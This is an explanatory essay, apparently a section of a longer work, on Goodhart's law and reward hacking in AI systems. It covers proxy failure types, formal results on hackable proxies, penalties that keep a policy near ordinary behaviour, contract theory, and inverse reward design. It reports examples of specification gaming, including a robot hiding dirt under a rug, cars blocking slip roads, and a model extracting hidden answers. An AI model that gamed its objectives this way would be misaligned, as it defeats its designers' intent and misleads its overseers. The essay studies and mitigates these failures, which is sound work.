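
The regressional type needs no change in anyone's behaviour. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model,

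measure = goal + random error

If goal and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, someone who scores 4 points above average will typically be 2 points better than average and 2 points luckier. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the basketball example, suggests that this is the easiest type to deal with, because a statistician can discount high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant say it can't be avoided. Both are right, because discounting corrects the forecast but doesn't show which high scorers were lucky.

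In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which maximising the measure too far becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. If they are common enough, the highest scores will mostly reflect errors. The few Facebook posts with ranking scores of a billion look like an example, because they were presumably not millions of times more meaningful than the rest.

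Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the measure may have worked in every case seen so far. For example, a straight line may fit the available data well but be badly wrong outside the range of that data.

Causal failures can happen even when the original relationship was measured correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many in one area that they slow the wind. Informative chatbot answers tend to be long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that a reward model could therefore learn to use length as a sign of quality, and that selecting for its score would then produce longer answers that are no better.

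A related mistake is to reward a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent has to pass through an intermediate state with negative value to reach a very valuable one, after which it spends a long time in a state worth nothing. If the objective also rewards the intermediate state, even by a small amount compared with the goal, the best policy under that objective is to stay there forever. The agent then keeps collecting reward while making the true outcome steadily worse. The boat in CoastRunners similarly got stuck hitting blocks, which was supposed to help it around the course.

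The adversarial type requires a person or system that responds to the measure, as BuzzFeed's staff and the Polish party did when Facebook changed its formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this type out of its experiments because the models of 2022 weren't capable enough to manipulate a measure deliberately, and it warned that its results might not hold once models were. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden answers suggests the warning was justified.

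### Can a proxy be impossible to exploit?

It would help to know in advance that a proxy was safe to maximise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a strict definition of safety. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and *J*(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true objective are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

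*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy objective given to the robot counts only the attic and bedroom, the robot can't raise its proxy score by switching to a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner. But if the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth 1 point to the owner instead of 2.

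Leaving out fine detail can be just as risky. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, and the proxy gives 1 point for each room. This proxy is safe, but it wouldn't be if the kitchen were worth 3. Cleaning the attic and bedroom would then score 2 on the proxy and cleaning only the kitchen would score 1, even though the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth 2.5.

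These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can instead decide at random whether to clean a room, the first safe proxy can become unsafe. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 versus 0.9) but has a lower true value (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Their result applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which roughly means that there is room to adjust a policy's probabilities slightly in every direction without leaving the set. On such a set, a proxy and a true objective can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score, so no useful simplification of the goal is unhackable.

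The result applies to the set of all policies that choose actions based on the current state, with or without randomness. It also applies to the set of policies that come within a fixed margin of the best proxy score, and to the set of policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or removing most of the randomness, therefore doesn't help.

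The result doesn't cover finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two policies in a finite set behave differently, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. But the designer may not know the true objective in enough detail to find it.

Under this very strict definition, a proxy is hackable even if the policy it undervalues is an excellent one that no robot would ever find. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. They conclude that developers who maximise a reward should limit either the available policies or how hard the system optimises.

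One way to limit the policies a machine can learn is to penalise known ways of gaming the objective. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated robot in a room of 25 squares, four of them dirty. A sensor counted the squares that looked clean, so the robot could raise the count either by taking dirt to a bin or by covering it with a rug. When trained on the sensor alone, the robot scored 23 without taking any dirt to the bin. A second robot, which lost points for covering dirt or for still carrying some at the end, also scored 23 but took two of the four pieces to the bin.

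Osei shows that, in this room, the sensor's total gain is exactly the amount of dirt delivered plus the amount covered or left undelivered. Limiting the tricks therefore guarantees a minimum amount of real cleaning for any given sensor gain, but only because the designer knew every possible trick. The second robot also trained on demonstrations of honest cleaning. When an earlier version lost those demonstrations partway through training, its performance fell back towards the first robot's, so the penalty probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The experiment also used only one room layout.

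### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Most proxies would fail Skalse and colleagues' test, yet many are useful. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore uses a weaker definition based on how people choose proxies. Designers pick a proxy that correlates with the goal under the ordinary behaviour they have in mind, which the paper represents as a *base policy*. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy.

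Average speed, for example, is a sensible proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. In a traffic simulation, self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the slip roads onto a motorway. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars on the slip roads were stuck. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so ordinary traffic would not have exposed the weakness in the measure.

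Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how much a policy can lose in this way. If *r* is the correlation between proxy and goal under the base policy,

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × *D*] / *r*

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. *D* is the new policy's distance from the base policy, which grows rapidly if the new policy often reaches situations that used to be rare. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If *D* is 1.2, the goal must improve by at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.2) / 0.8 = 0.35. If *D* is 2, the lower bound is −0.25, so the goal may have got worse. The formula doesn't apply to a policy that does things the base policy would never do.

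This helps explain why developers penalise a chatbot for moving away from the starting model. But the usual penalty compares the choices two policies make in the same situation, whereas *D* compares the situations they end up in. The two comparisons are equivalent for a single chatbot answer, but they can differ greatly over a long task. In one simulation, a system that gave a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step eventually let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range.

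The researchers tested both kinds of penalty in five simulations. The table shows scores on the true goal, where higher is better.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty | Penalty on *D* | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
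| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Maximising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy every time. Penalising *D* keeps the policy close to ordinary behaviour, which can prevent a disaster but can't make up for what the objective omits. It did better than the base policy every time, but the benefit varied. In traffic, it achieved about 84% of the improvement from training on the true goal, compared with only about 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions.

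These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they use the best penalty strength the researchers tried for each method, judged by the true score, which a real designer can't see. The theory suggests a strength based on *r*, but estimating *r* also requires some knowledge of the goal. In the chatbot test, the "true goal" was a larger reward model, which is only a stand-in for human judgement.

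*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to prove that maximising its corrected proxies does no worse than the base policy. This guarantee is useful if the base policy is good, but it sets a low standard if the base policy is already producing biased hiring decisions or a feed full of angry posts.

### Contracts and pay

Employers faced a version of this problem long before computer scientists did. Economists call it the *principal–agent problem*, in which a principal relies on an agent whose aims may differ and whose work is hard to observe. Ideally, their contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation, but real contracts never do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons.

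| Why contracts are incomplete | The equivalent for an AI objective |
|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee and write down every situation | Designers can't list everything that matters |
| Courts can't enforce some terms at a reasonable cost | Engineers can't build some rewards with current methods |
| The parties expect to learn more later | Designers find out what they left out once the system is running |

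A complete objective, like a complete contract, would usually be impossible to write or take far too much work, so more care would not prevent every gap between an objective and what people want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should treat this gap as permanent and design around it.

Pay schemes show what can happen when an agent's incentives are incomplete. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces the connection between AI rewards and pay to work including a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. They analysed workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bigger bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

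An employer may therefore do better with a small bonus, or none, even when the measure is accurate. If the helpline in the earlier example paid its staff only for hours spent answering calls, they would have a reason to spend all ten hours on calls. On a fixed wage, they would have no financial reason to neglect repairs and might divide their time sensibly.

Penalising a system for departing from its base policy has a similar effect to giving a worker a smaller bonus, because it weakens the incentive to raise the measure. But the penalty works only if the base policy already behaves reasonably, just as a fixed wage works only if people bring some care or habit to the job. A language model trained on human writing may have such habits, unlike the agent that steered the boat in CoastRunners.

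### The written objective as evidence

Courts sometimes fill a gap in a contract by asking what the parties must have intended. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues proposed that robots should interpret their objectives in a similar way. Their method, *inverse reward design*, assumes that a designer picked an objective because it produced good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. The objective is therefore evidence about the true goal, and is strongest as evidence for those situations.

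The method applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs:

P(goal | objective) ∝ P(objective | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely each possible goal seemed beforehand, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term is the chance that a designer with that goal would write this objective:

P(objective | goal) ∝ e^(*β* × *V*)

*V* measures how well the behaviour the objective produces in the design environment would serve the goal, and *β* measures how reliably designers choose good objectives. The robot turns these values into probabilities by comparing the objective with the others the designer could have written.

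In the 2017 example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferably along dirt paths rather than grass. The designer doesn't think about lava, because there is none where they expect to use the robot. The robot is then sent somewhere with lava.

Suppose reaching the target earns 20 points and each step subtracts 1. In the design environment, the robot can take four steps across grass or six along a path. The designer's objective includes a penalty for grass, so the robot takes the path. If the designer really cares about the grass, crossing it subtracts another 5 points. The last column below sets *β* at 1 and assumes the designer's only alternative was an objective without the penalty.

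| Possible goal | Value of the path | Value of crossing the grass | Chance of writing the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass matters | 14 | 11 | 95% |
| Grass doesn't matter | 14 | 16 | 12% |

If both goals seemed equally likely at first, the chance that grass matters is now 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or about 89%. The objective provides no such evidence about lava. The designer didn't expect the robot to meet any, so they would have written the same objective whether they hated lava or didn't mind it. The robot should therefore stay as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

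Suppose the robot can reach a target in four steps across lava or eight steps around it. If it takes its objective literally, lava carries no penalty, so the direct route is worth 16 points and the detour 12. But if it starts with a 10% suspicion that touching lava loses 100 points, the direct route is worth 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × (−84) = 6 on average, so the robot goes around. The robot in the 2017 work was also designed to avoid routes that could turn out badly under some plausible goal.

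The main objection is that the true goal has to be among the possibilities the robot considers. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's initial probability by the evidence, so a goal left off the list, which starts at zero, stays at zero. If every goal on the robot's list concerned only distance and grass, it would cross the lava with high confidence in the wrong goal. Similarly, a social feed that considered only weights for likes, comments and shares could never learn that people care whether the comments are kind.

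Adding more possible goals helps, but a cautious robot may then refuse to go near anything new, however harmless, because anything unfamiliar might be disastrous. The designer still has to decide which possibilities to consider and how likely each one is, which takes some of the same foresight as writing a good objective.

The method also assumes that designers test their objectives. A data scientist who reuses a target variable from an earlier project may have tested it on very different people, or not at all. The robot would then draw firm conclusions from a choice nobody made with its task in mind.

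*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes a simpler method that gives less weight to a reward when several estimates of its value disagree or when human raters do. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in simulations, but the raters were simulated too. The method assumes that bigger errors come with more disagreement. This seems reasonable for unfamiliar situations, but the method would do little about flattery if most raters liked being flattered.
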